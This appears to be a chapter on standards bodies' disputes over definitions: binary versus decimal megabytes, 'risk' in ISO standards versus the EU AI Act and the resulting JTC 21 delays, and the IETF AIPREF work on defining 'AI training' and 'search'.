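Consumer products based on DS-UWB came first. eWeek reported in January 2006 that Belkin and Gefen had products based on Freescale's chips, while the MB-OFDM companies, by then organised as the WiMedia Alliance, had none yet. WiMedia had taken its design to another standards body, Ecma International, which published it as a standard in December 2005. That design became the basis for Certified Wireless USB, which appeared in some laptops and adapters but never became common. Bluetooth's developers also chose it in 2006, but the high-speed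 version they released in 2009 used Wi-Fi instead. WiMedia closed that year.

For most people, Wi-Fi and ordinary cables did the job that 802.15.3a was meant to do. Another group, 802.15.4a, did agree on a draft for slower UWB radios while 802.15.3a was deadlocked, and later standards in the same family let phones and car keys use UWB to measure their distance from other devices.

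## IEC and IEEE, since 1998: how many bytes are in a megabyte?

The ultra-wideband group spent three years on its dispute and published no standard. The committees that dealt with "megabyte", which could mean either 1,000,000 or 1,048,576 bytes, finished theirs. The IEC approved new words for the larger quantities in 1998, and the IEEE followed in 2002. But usage has changed little, and laptop specification sheets still use "GB" in one sense for memory and another for storage.

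### Where the two meanings came from

A processor finds a location in memory by sending a binary number along a set of wires, and each extra wire doubles the number of locations it can reach. Ten wires can reach 1,024 locations, which is close to 1,000, so engineers borrowed the metric prefix "kilo" for that number. Twenty wires can reach 1,048,576, which they called "mega". According to IEEE's *Draft Standard for Prefixes for Binary Multiples* (2002), this caused no trouble in the 1960s and 1970s, because the numbers differed little and everyone who used computers knew what the words meant.

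Disk makers had no reason to count in powers of two. A disk's capacity depends on how many platters, tracks and sectors its designers can fit in, and it is rarely a round number in binary. IBM's first commercial disk drive, in 1956, had 50,000 sectors of 100 characters each, so IBM gave its capacity as 5 million characters. Telecommunications engineers also counted in powers of ten. But operating systems such as Windows and the early Macintosh system reported disk space in the binary units that programmers used for memory.

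The "1.44 MB" diskette used a third megabyte, of 1,024,000 bytes, since it held 1,440 × 1,024 bytes. In *A Lesson in Megabytes*, Bruce Barrow (1997), of IEEE's committee on quantities and units, wrote that once ordinary people bought computers, it was no longer true that "everybody" knew what a megabyte was, because most of the new users knew only that a kilometre is 1,000 metres.

### A gap that grows with the prefix

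Each step up the scale multiplies the ratio between the two meanings by 1.024, so after *n* steps it is 1.024 to the power *n*.

| Prefix | Decimal value | Binary value | Binary value is larger by | A decimal drive looks smaller by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kilo | 1,000 | 1,024 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| mega | 1,000,000 | 1,048,576 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| giga | 1,000,000,000 | 1,073,741,824 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| tera | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 10.0% | 9.1% |

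The last column applies when the maker counts in decimal and the computer in binary. A 1 TB drive, for example, holds 1,000,000,000,000 bytes. The computer divides that by 1,073,741,824 and shows about 931 GB, so the buyer sees 69 GB fewer than expected, although no bytes are missing. The shortfall is 6.9 per cent because the computer is displaying gigabytes. If it displayed terabytes, it would show 0.91 TB, a shortfall of 9.1 per cent.

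The same mismatch was trivial in the early 1980s. A "10 MB" drive then held 10,027,008 bytes, which a computer counting in binary would display as 9.56 MB. The apparent shortfall of the 1 TB drive is larger than the combined capacity of 7,000 such drives.

Manufacturers could get the explanation wrong too. The IEEE draft reproduced an answer from a widely distributed 1999 instruction manual, which told owners of a 6.4 GB drive that their operating system would show about 6.1 GB. The writer had divided 6.4 billion bytes by 1,000 binary megabytes. Dividing by 1,024 binary megabytes, which make up a binary gigabyte, gives 5.96 GB.

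### The IEC's new words

IEEE glossaries had once recorded both the decimal and binary meanings of "mega". Barrow reported that by January 1997 the IEEE Standards Board had decided that "mega" in IEEE standards would mean 1,000,000. Authors could use the binary meaning for an interim period if they pointed it out each time. The decision left engineers who needed the binary quantities without a name for them.

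People had been suggesting names since 1968, when one person proposed the Greek letter kappa for 1,024 and another proposed "bK", noting that computer printers of the day would struggle with either. In 1995 a nomenclature committee of the chemists' international union proposed "kibi", "mebi", "gibi" and "tebi", which join the first two letters of each metric prefix to "bi", from "binary". The union did not adopt them, but the IEEE took up the idea with ISO and the IEC in 1996.

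The IEC approved the prefixes in December 1998, according to NASA's *Prefixes for binary multiples*, and published them in January 1999. The symbols are Ki, Mi, Gi and so on. A mebibyte (MiB) is 1,048,576 bytes and a gibibyte (GiB) is 1,073,741,824. The IEC has since extended the series to match new metric prefixes, most recently with "robi" and "quebi" in 2025.

Along with introducing the new words, the IEC reaffirmed that the metric prefixes always mean powers of ten, a position shared by the bodies that maintain the metric system. Disk makers therefore had nothing to change, while memory makers and programmers were supposed to give up a word they had used for decades.

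### A ballot without manufacturers

The IEEE authorised its own version, IEEE 1541, on 8 December 1998. In January 2000 Barrow sent a draft to the IEEE's Computer Society for comment, and Carlo (2000) passed it on to IEEE 802 as *Proposed standard for binary prefixes*. The IEEE renewed the authorisation in May 2002, and the ballot ended by July. Of the 16 members of the balloting group, 15 voted yes and one did not vote.

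Howard Frazier, a member of IEEE 802 who had spent four years on the panel that reviews IEEE ballots, found that result suspicious. All the balloters had registered as government, academic, general-interest or user members, and none represented a maker of chips, computers, storage devices or commercial software. In *Kibis in Kauai*, Frazier could not recall another ballot without a single producer. In the same exchange, Jeffree (2002) wanted the Standards Board to declare the ballot invalid and form a new group after perhaps six months' notice. Roger Marks, who supported the standard, replied that it was no secret, since IEEE 802 had received a draft almost three years earlier. Both sides had a point, because the units committee had asked for comments but had not visibly invited anyone to join the vote.

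The draft's stated aims were to keep the metric prefixes unambiguous for the general public and to give specialists a precise way to express binary quantities. It therefore specified that the metric prefixes "shall not be used to denote multiplication by powers of two". An earlier draft would have kept the new words out of manuals and labels for the general public, but the committee dropped that limit.

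Frazier worried mainly about enforcement. The units committee routinely edited other groups' drafts after their ballots had closed. In one recent case it had insisted on replacing metric prefixes with kibi, mebi and gibi. The Standards Board refused and upheld its refusal on appeal, and the parties settled on writing the numbers out in full. Frazier feared that other groups would lose such disputes once 1541 was a standard.

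IEEE 802 asked the Standards Board to approve IEEE 1541 for trial use only, so that the approval would last two years instead of five and people could comment before the standard became permanent. The Board approved it for trial use on 11 December 2002.

Some engineers thought that standards did not need the new words. In August 2003 Pat Thaler of Agilent, in a message that Jeffree (2003) included in *Just when you thought you had all this figured out*, pointed out that standards usually give an exact figure such as 65,536 or 2³² − 1. This is a good argument for specifications, because the largest number that fits in 16 bits is 65,535, and rounding it to "64 kibi" would introduce an error of one. But nobody would print such figures on a box in a shop, and Thaler agreed that most of the confusion arose there.

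That month Frazier (2003) complained that the units committee was "on a mission to make kibis the law of the land", and reminded colleagues that 1541 would become a full standard if they did nothing. The trial period ended without a negative comment, and the IEEE promoted 1541 in March 2005. The critics had known of the deadline and had their objections ready, so they probably no longer cared enough to object.

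The standard later nearly lapsed for lack of attention. The IEEE reaffirmed it in 2008 and authorised a revision in 2016. The first ballot on the revision closed in June 2018, but the working group was still going through the comments in March 2021, when it decided to start again with a new balloting group (IEEE, *P1541 WG Minutes*, 2021). Two days later the IEEE made the old edition inactive (IEEE, 2003). All five members of the group attended its next meeting, in August, and declined to rule on how to pronounce "kibi", according to that meeting's minutes (IEEE, *P1541 WG Minutes*, 2021). Someone also asked whether the IEEE still needed the document, because an ISO/IEC standard contained essentially the same material. The IEEE approved the revision that December and published it in February 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The project was slow but not stalled, because the comments concerned wording and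 nobody was defending the other meaning of "mega".

### The memory industry keeps its megabyte

JEDEC, which writes standards for memory chips, did not follow the IEC. In December 2002, the month the IEEE approved 1541, JEDEC issued a dictionary of terms that defined kilo, mega and giga as powers of two when they describe memory capacity. JEDEC explained that it included these definitions only to reflect common usage, and quoted a statement from another standard that the practice often causes confusion. But JEDEC's specifications continued to use them. In a 2014 JEDEC standard for low-power memory, a 4 Gb chip holds 4,294,967,296 bits.

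The two meanings of "megabyte" do little harm to memory buyers. A memory chip's capacity is based on powers of two because of its address wires, so nobody expects a 512 MB module to hold exactly 512,000,000 bytes. The two meanings do the most harm when a product is labeled in decimal units but a computer displays its capacity in binary units, as happens with disks.

### Drive buyers in court

US buyers began to sue in 2004. In each case the maker had used the meaning that the IEC and the IEEE endorsed.

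| Case | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vroegh v. makers of flash memory cards, filed 2004 | A 256 MB card showed 244 MB | Settled: 10 per cent off a future online purchase, and a definition of the unit on packaging |
| Safier v. Western Digital, filed 2005 | Hard drives showed less than their labelled capacity | Settled in 2006: free backup software, a disclaimer, and $500,000 in fees and expenses for the buyers' lawyers |
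| Cho v. Seagate | Drives sold from 2001 to 2007 overstated usable storage by 7 per cent | Settled: a 5 per cent refund or free backup software |
| Dinan v. SanDisk, filed 2018 | Flash drives sold as 4 GB showed 3.73 GB | Dismissed in 2020, and on appeal in 2021 |

The plaintiffs in the first case acknowledged that the standards defined a megabyte as a million bytes, but argued that the industry had largely ignored those standards. Western Digital said it could not be expected to "reform the software industry". The makers that settled admitted no wrongdoing and could keep counting in decimal as long as they said so.

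SanDisk won in the Ninth Circuit's *John Dinan v. Sandisk LLC* (2021) because its label followed the official definition of "giga". Under California law, a court cannot condemn as unfair a practice that the legislature permits. The judges found that state and federal statutes permit the metric system as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it. NIST's guide defines "giga" as 1,000,000,000, forbids the binary meaning, and gives "gibi" as the prefix for that. The label was therefore lawful whatever buyers had assumed. The contract claim also failed, partly because the packaging defined a GB as one billion bytes. The decision is non-precedential, so other courts need not follow it.

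The ruling protected companies that used the old word in its official sense, but did not require anyone to use the new words. The makers of the operating systems whose displays had confused the buyers were not defendants.

### Who uses the new words

Linux adopted the distinction between decimal and binary units early. Its programmers' manual gives an example of a start-up message that uses both, reporting a disk of 61,473 MB (decimal) with a cache of 2,048 KiB (binary). HPE's *Prefixes for Binary and Decimal Multiples* sets out both series for customers. A 2011 Seagate manual gave one drive's speed in both units, as 89 to 160 MiB/s and 93 to 168 MB/s.

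Other software makers kept the familiar names but switched to decimal units. Since 2009 Apple's Mac operating system has counted a gigabyte of disk space as 1,000,000,000 bytes, so a 1 TB drive shows up as 1 TB. Ubuntu and Debian, two versions of Linux, also use decimal megabytes and gigabytes for disks and files. This removes the mismatch that led to the lawsuits, and users do not have to learn anything. In February 2024, however, Metric Views' *What are binary prefixes?* (2024) reported that Windows still calculated disk space in binary units and labelled the results GB and TB.

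| Who | What "GB" means | Word for the binary quantity |
|---|---|---|
| IEC, IEEE and NIST | 1,000,000,000 bytes | GiB |
| Makers of disks and flash drives | 1,000,000,000 bytes | Rarely needed |
| Apple, for disk space | 1,000,000,000 bytes | Not needed |
| Memory makers and JEDEC | 1,073,741,824 bytes | GB |
| Windows | 1,073,741,824 bytes | GB |

The IEC could finish its text because it did not need the memory makers or Microsoft to agree, and the IEEE's balloting group included nobody from either. For the same reason, approval put little pressure on them to change. The IEEE can hold its own standards to its definitions, but it has no power over how memory modules are labeled or what software displays on a screen. Advertisers in the Do Not Track group could likewise ignore the W3C's definition, but they had income to protect, while Microsoft and the memory makers mainly had habits and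 compatibility to preserve.

Coining a word also clarifies the new term more readily than the old one. Anyone who reads "GiB" knows which quantity the writer meant, even if few others use the term. But "GB" stays ambiguous, even for people who have adopted the standard, until everyone stops using it for the binary quantity. IBM's 2011 style guide, written twelve years after the IEC published its prefixes, noted that most products and documentation still used metric prefixes for binary quantities. It told IBM's writers to match what the product displayed and explain the system to readers.

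## ISO and the EU AI Act: two definitions of "risk"

ISO defines "risk" in one way for managers and in another for product-safety engineers. This caused few problems while each definition stayed within its own field. That changed in 2024, when the European Union passed its AI Act. The Act uses the engineers' definition, while ISO's main standards on managing AI use the managers' definition. This mismatch is one reason a European committee had to write new standards for the Act, and the committee has run well behind schedule.

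### Effects on objectives and harm to people

ISO 31000, a guideline for managing risk in any organisation, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation, welcome or not, from what the organisation expected. By this definition, a shop faces a risk if it may sell more umbrellas than planned, not only if it may sell fewer.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on writing safety requirements into standards, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so risk under Guide 51 is always undesirable.

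ISO keeps both definitions because it writes for readers with different needs. The designer of a circular saw needs to know how often it will injure people and how badly, regardless of the effect on sales. A finance director has to plan for exchange rates, fires and the departure of key staff, most of which don't injure anyone. In 2002, an ISO vocabulary of risk terms defined risk as the combination of the probability of an event and its consequence, and referred readers to Guide 51 for safety. ISO replaced the general definition with the "effect of uncertainty" in 2009, the year it first published ISO 31000, but did not change the one in Guide 51.

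The two documents also differ on who decides how much risk is too much. Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its own limits based on its objectives, whereas Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society.

Article 3 of the AI Act repeats the Guide 51 definition of risk almost word for word, but the Act applies it more widely. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems (companies that develop such systems and sell them or use them under their own name) to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Guide 51's definition of harm leaves out rights, and the Act does not define harm.

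ISO's standards for AI draw on ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk and uses the ISO 31000 vocabulary. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. It shortens the ISO 31000 definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty".

| Document | Risk means | Whose losses count | Can a risk be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
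| ISO 31000 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | The organisation's | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | As in ISO 31000 | The organisation's, with advice to consider people affected | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effect of uncertainty | The organisation's, plus a separate assessment of impacts on people and society | Yes |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Probability and severity of harm | People's health, property, the environment | No |
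| AI Act, Article 3 | Probability and severity of harm | Under Article 9, people's health, safety and fundamental rights | No |

### One hiring tool, two assessments

In a hypothetical case, a retailer builds a tool to screen its job applications. The Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, so the retailer counts as the provider of a high-risk system. Each year 2,000 qualified people, 400 of them over 50, apply for 200 jobs. The tool wrongly rejects 160 of them: 80 of the 1,600 younger applicants (5 per cent) and 80 of the 400 older ones (20 per cent).

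The retailer's risk manager starts from the company's objectives, which are to fill the jobs cheaply and with qualified people. The wrongful rejections barely affect either objective, because 1,840 qualified people still get through, more than nine for each job. The manager puts two items in the risk register. One is a 2 per cent chance of an age-discrimination claim costing €500,000, an average loss of €10,000 a year. The other is a 50 per cent chance that the tool saves €60,000 more of recruiters' time than the budget assumed, an average gain of €30,000. The net effect of the uncertainty is an average gain of €20,000. Closing the age gap would be worth at most €10,000 a year to the retailer, and insurance against claims might cost less.

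An assessor using the Act's definition starts from the applicants. A qualified applicant over 50 has a one-in-five chance of being wrongly rejected, four times the chance for a younger one. If recruiters choose at random among the people the tool lets through, older applicants get about 35 jobs a year, compared with 40 if the tool made no errors. The retailer hires 200 people either way, so its own figures don't show this loss. The time saved for recruiters cannot offset the loss, and insurance would pay the retailer, not the people it turned away. Article 9 would require the retailer to eliminate or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible.

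The second assessment is harder to finish, though, because the risk manager can estimate the cost of a lawsuit in euros but has no agreed unit for the severity of an unfair rejection.

### Why ISO's AI standards did not suffice

The Act states what high-risk systems must achieve and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests in support of a law and cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the system as meeting the matching legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. A standard that confers this presumption has to protect the same people the law protects.

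The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), explained in 2024 why the existing international texts fell short. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by Josep Soler Garrido and six colleagues, gave four main reasons:

- International work on AI tended to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, whereas the Act is about risks to individuals.
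- It looked at the organisation and its procedures, whereas the Act regulates products and services.
- Documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894 whatever its definition of risk.
- Existing international standards did not cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It later told the European Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and in the purpose of the two systems, and had ruled the standard unsuitable.

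Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly argue that the difference is smaller than the definitions suggest. The standard requires organisations to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and society, and ISO/IEC 23894 lists fairness and safety among the objectives an organisation might adopt. If the invented retailer made fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, it would record the age gap in its risk register. But the retailer could choose not to adopt that objective, and a law has to bind companies that would make that choice.

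A new definition alone, even one borrowed from Guide 51, would not have solved the problem either, because auditors who certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001 do not test its products. They check that the company has suitable procedures and follows them, which does not show how many older applicants a particular tool rejects.

The European Commission used its standardisation request to prevent disputes over terms. The amended version, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), allows drafters to build on ISO and IEC texts only where these fit the Act's definitions. A standard may not contradict a definition in the Act. If it words one differently without contradicting it, the foreword must point this out, and the Act's version prevails. The request repeats the Act's definition of risk and defines "accuracy" as a system's ability to perform the task it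 was designed for, which it distinguishes from the narrower "statistical accuracy". It does not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, whose evaluation has its own terminology problems.

### JTC 21 and its two deadlines

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, whose members are national standards bodies. The two organizations had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act.

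| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC create JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards in ten areas, due by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a new deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures; the draft of EN 18286, on quality management, goes out for public comment |
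| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first harmonised standard for the Act |

The ten areas are risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements).

Official documents give different dates for the second deadline. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a JTC 21 presentation that EU governments' delegates received that September, gives August 2026. The request, which is the legal text, sets 31 August 2025 for both the standards and the final report. Most high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, which may explain the mix-up. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

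The Commission therefore gave the committee less than ten weeks from 23 June 2025. JTC 21 expected its first mature drafts to reach public consultation only in the last quarter of that year, so it could not have met the deadline. The Commission had been reviewing the drafts and attending the meetings, so it must have known this.

### The exceptional measures of October 2025

European standards normally go through much the same stages as ISO's, with public comment and a first vote by the national members (the Enquiry), then revisions and a second vote (the Formal Vote). On 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this process for JTC 21, aiming to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

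Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the Enquiry. If the Enquiry vote was positive, the members would skip the Formal Vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

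Deferring comments to the next version is the more serious concession. Suppose a consumer group points out during the Enquiry that a draft would let the invented retailer ignore the age gap. If enough national members approve the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC publish it with the flaw, and providers could rely on it until a second edition appears. Under the usual procedure, the drafters could have fixed the text before the last vote. Experts in the working groups also lost influence, because they could now only comment on what a smaller group had written for the six drafts.

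CEN and CENELEC called the decision exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the four EU-funded organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions in standards work. The Enquiry also remained open to everyone, which protects outsiders better than working-group meetings do, but only if the drafters have to act on outsiders' comments.

### A postponed law and a first standard

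In the W3C, IETF and IEEE disputes, delays hurt the people who wanted to use the standards. With the AI Act, the Commission proposed changing the law instead. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that on 19 November 2025 the Commission presented a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Under the package, the Act's duties for high-risk systems would start only once standards or other compliance support were available, with fixed dates as a backstop.

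The EU then amended the Act in 2026. The preamble of the amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, refers to the "delayed preparation of standards". The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to a timeline by the software firm Lumenova AI (2025, since updated). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, revised October 2026) says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

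The first standard, EN 18286, arrived in the meantime. It specifies the quality management system that Article 17 requires. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the Formal Vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, so the standard did not take the October shortcut. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption to 12 July and reports that the standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It took effect more than thirteen months after the second deadline, and it covers one of the ten areas in the request.

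Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 can still make use of it under the new standard. According to *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, they can use a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing management system. Neither ISO nor the EU has had to give up its definition of "risk". A company can keep using ISO's definition in its boardroom and use the Act's in the file it prepares for regulators, provided that its staff know which is which.

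### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and that the public had a right to know who the experts in JTC 21 worked for, since harmonised standards are part of EU law. It also wanted consultants to disclose their clients and the committee to publish its minutes and working documents.

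The Commission replied in February 2026 that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. According to a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because an independent expert may well be a consultant with industry clients. The Commission also declined to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

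The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it meaningfully reviews the finished texts. But Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested ways to do so. The decision did not settle which interests had shaped the drafts, and the inquiry did not cover the causes of the delay.

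JTC 21's drafts and minutes are confidential, unlike the Do Not Track group's emails, so outsiders' evidence about its delays comes mostly from the organisations responsible for the work.

### How much of the delay came from the word

Part of the delay came from a schedule that was too short. The first deadline gave JTC 21 about 23 months to cover ten areas, while ISO now allows 36 months for a single standard to reach the approval stage. The vote on EN 18286 closed less than 37 months after the Commission's first request, so the text was roughly on time by ISO's standard, though very late by the Commission's.

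The law was also unfinished when the work began. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not define risk, and the European Parliament proposed the definition in June 2023, a month after the request. The final text appeared in July 2024, nine months before the standards were due. Drafters could guess much earlier how the law would define risk, because the Act followed the pattern of EU product-safety legislation, but they did not yet have a definition to cite.

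The most direct evidence on the drafts is a February 2025 review of all of them by about a dozen Commission officials and JRC staff. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman does not list definitions among the main problems. In its brief a few months earlier, the JRC likewise blamed difficulty in agreeing on new work items and their scope, which it said had tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees.

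Staffing also contributed to the delay. According to the JTC 21 presentation, many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. In a Substack post on the delay, Adam Leon Smith also cited the standards bodies' limited resources and the EU's request for standards in areas with no established state of the art. He pointed out that harmonised standards are often late. The cement industry has waited more than ten years for the revision of one standard, even though no one disputes the definition of cement. JTC 21 had enough people, and in October 2025 the boards tried to fix the delay by giving the drafting to a smaller group.

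The Commission had explicitly rejected an ISO standard for quality management over its concept of risk, yet quality management was the first area to produce a finished standard, EN 18286. If the definition of "risk" had been the main obstacle to standardization, EN 18286 should have been among the last. One case is not conclusive, and the drafters had a model in the quality standards for other regulated products, as the JRC noted.

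If the Act had used ISO's definition of risk, CEN and CENELEC might have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard with modest changes and avoided much of the drafting. The JRC's other objections would still have applied, above all that the ISO texts cover organisations rather than products. The two definitions probably caused a small part of the delay by ruling out this option. The deadlines, the wide scope and the shortage of experienced drafters probably caused most of it. There is no public record of JTC 21 stalling because members insisted on rival meanings of risk.

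They could hardly have done so after 2024, because the definition was by then fixed in law. In the TAG's debate over "information resource", by contrast, no one had the authority to impose an answer. If the committee fails altogether, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act, although it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so at that stage.

The legislators could not choose a scale for severity in the same way. The request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" wherever applicable, and the JRC wants standards to specify how providers should select and justify their tests. But it accepts that a general standard may be unable to set accuracy thresholds for every system. The invented retailer would know that the 15-point gap between its age groups was a risk in the Act's sense, but it would still have to decide how severe the risk was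 and defend that decision to a regulator.

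## IETF, 2025 to 2026: what counts as "AI training" and "search"?

The IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) has had to write its own definitions of "AI training" and "search", whereas the drafters of standards for the EU's AI Act could take their definition of "risk" from the law. Since early 2025 the group has been working on a way for websites to tell companies whether they may use a page to train AI models or show it in search results. It planned to finish in August 2025, but in October 2026 the definitions were still open, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a training opt-out that one Anthropic engineer had written up separately.

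### A vocabulary and a place to put it

Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) which parts of the site to leave alone. The IETF published the format as RFC 9309 in 2022. Owners can use the file to ask a named crawler not to fetch a page, but not to state what the crawler's owner may do with a page after fetching it. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data therefore depends on each company to offer a separate name for training, and has to keep a list of those names.

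AIPREF is to "standardize building blocks" for expressing preferences about how content is collected and processed for AI, according to minutes from the IETF (2025) that quote its charter. The group is writing two documents. The vocabulary draft, edited by Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, defines categories of use. The attachment draft specifies how to connect a preference to a page, through robots.txt or a header that the server sends with the page. The charter rules out work on technical enforcement and on auditing AI training, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*.

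The IETF's *Short Usage Strings for AI* (February 2025) used the string `ai=n,search=y`, and the working group's later format is similar. A site writes `train-ai=n, search=y`, and the company reading it records each category as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If a site's statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies. The company then decides for itself whether to follow the preference.

European policy gives the vocabulary more force than that suggests. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, traced the project partly to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to follow machine-readable preferences. The signatories include most of the largest American and European model developers. The IETF's definitions could therefore determine what these companies have promised.

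The dispute concerns two ways of using a web page. In training, a developer uses example data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a trained model receives the page's text along with a user's question and uses that text to write an answer, but its parameters do not change. Grounding is a kind of inference, the engineering term for running a trained model.

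### The last call that failed

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), in its editors' copy of 18 July 2025, had categories for AI Training, Generative AI Training, Search and AI Use. A broader category, Automated Processing, had replaced "text and data mining". According to Keller's own organisation, Open Future (2026), the definitions of automated processing and the two kinds of training had barely changed since the first draft. The argument was about AI Use, where Open Future called the positions on inference irreconcilable.

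A small design team had met in London on 17 and 18 July. According to its notes, IETF's *London 2025.07.17-18* (2025), one member asked where classifiers belonged, since generative models can also classify. Another called the current definition the best balance the team could find. A third, worried about the pace of the technology, asked how the group would keep up "in the context of the IETF process". Three days later, the full working group still aimed to submit its documents in August.

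The two-week last call opened on 5 September. By then the Keller and Thomson text no longer included the AI Use category, so it offered no way to refuse grounding specifically. On the final day, Chris Needham of the BBC sent a detailed objection. Needham wrote that publishers had been asking for a grounding category since an IETF-related workshop in 2024, and that BBC research had found that AI-generated answers could introduce errors and biases absent from the original articles.

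Needham's main complaint was about "search". The draft excluded summaries from the Search category, but it described search as directing users to the location of an asset, and an AI answer with links arguably does that too. Publishers depend on search for readers and could not realistically refuse it, so if "search" included AI answers, they would have to accept those as well. Needham also found Automated Processing far too broad for a publisher worried about generative AI, and argued that "no preference" might suggest that a site did not mind how companies used its pages.

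IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows that the IETF moved the group's deadlines from August 2025 to August 2026 on 23 September. In IETF slides for the next meeting, in Zürich, the chairs wrote that the last call "has failed". They recalled "strong momentum" after an earlier meeting in Brussels, but many people had since joined, and it had become clear only then how strongly people disagreed. The chairs thought consensus on a training preference was possible but saw less agreement on use and inference.

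### Zürich: defining uses by what comes out

At the October 2025 meeting, the group moved from input-based to output-based categories, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026). Input-based categories cover the process a company feeds a page into, such as training, while output-based categories cover the result, such as a model, an answer or a list of links.

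In November the editors explained the redesign in slides for the IETF. "Foundation Model Creation" would replace generative AI training, because they considered "foundation model" a better-defined term and wanted to avoid arguing over the meaning of "AI model". A new category, "AI Output", would focus on observable outcomes, including output that people might read instead of the original. The group had not decided whether to keep a top-level category. Supporters wanted it to cover uses nobody had thought of yet, while opponents feared unintended consequences.

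Observable outcomes work well for defining grounding, because a publisher can compare an AI answer with the article. They work less well for training, because an outsider usually cannot tell whether a particular page went into a model. Defining training in terms of the model shifted the argument to the word "foundation".

At the IETF meeting that month, Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, took the group through four terms, starting with the most solid: foundation models, search, AI output and automated processing. The next published draft, on 1 December, kept only the first two. In it, Keller and Thomson defined "Foundation Model Production" as using an asset "to train or fine-tune a foundation model", and described foundation models as large models trained on very large numbers of assets. A search application had to link to the page and could represent it only with excerpts "drawn verbatim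 from it".

Other proposals were also circulating. One from October, IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), set out its own preference categories for search and AI training.

### Taking words out

In March, Nottingham told the IETF (2026), "We have taken a lot of the contentious terms out of the vocabulary." Nottingham added that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them. AI Output had seemed promising in Zürich but had since drawn criticism. The minutes also record a fear that a site refusing training might lose its place in search results.

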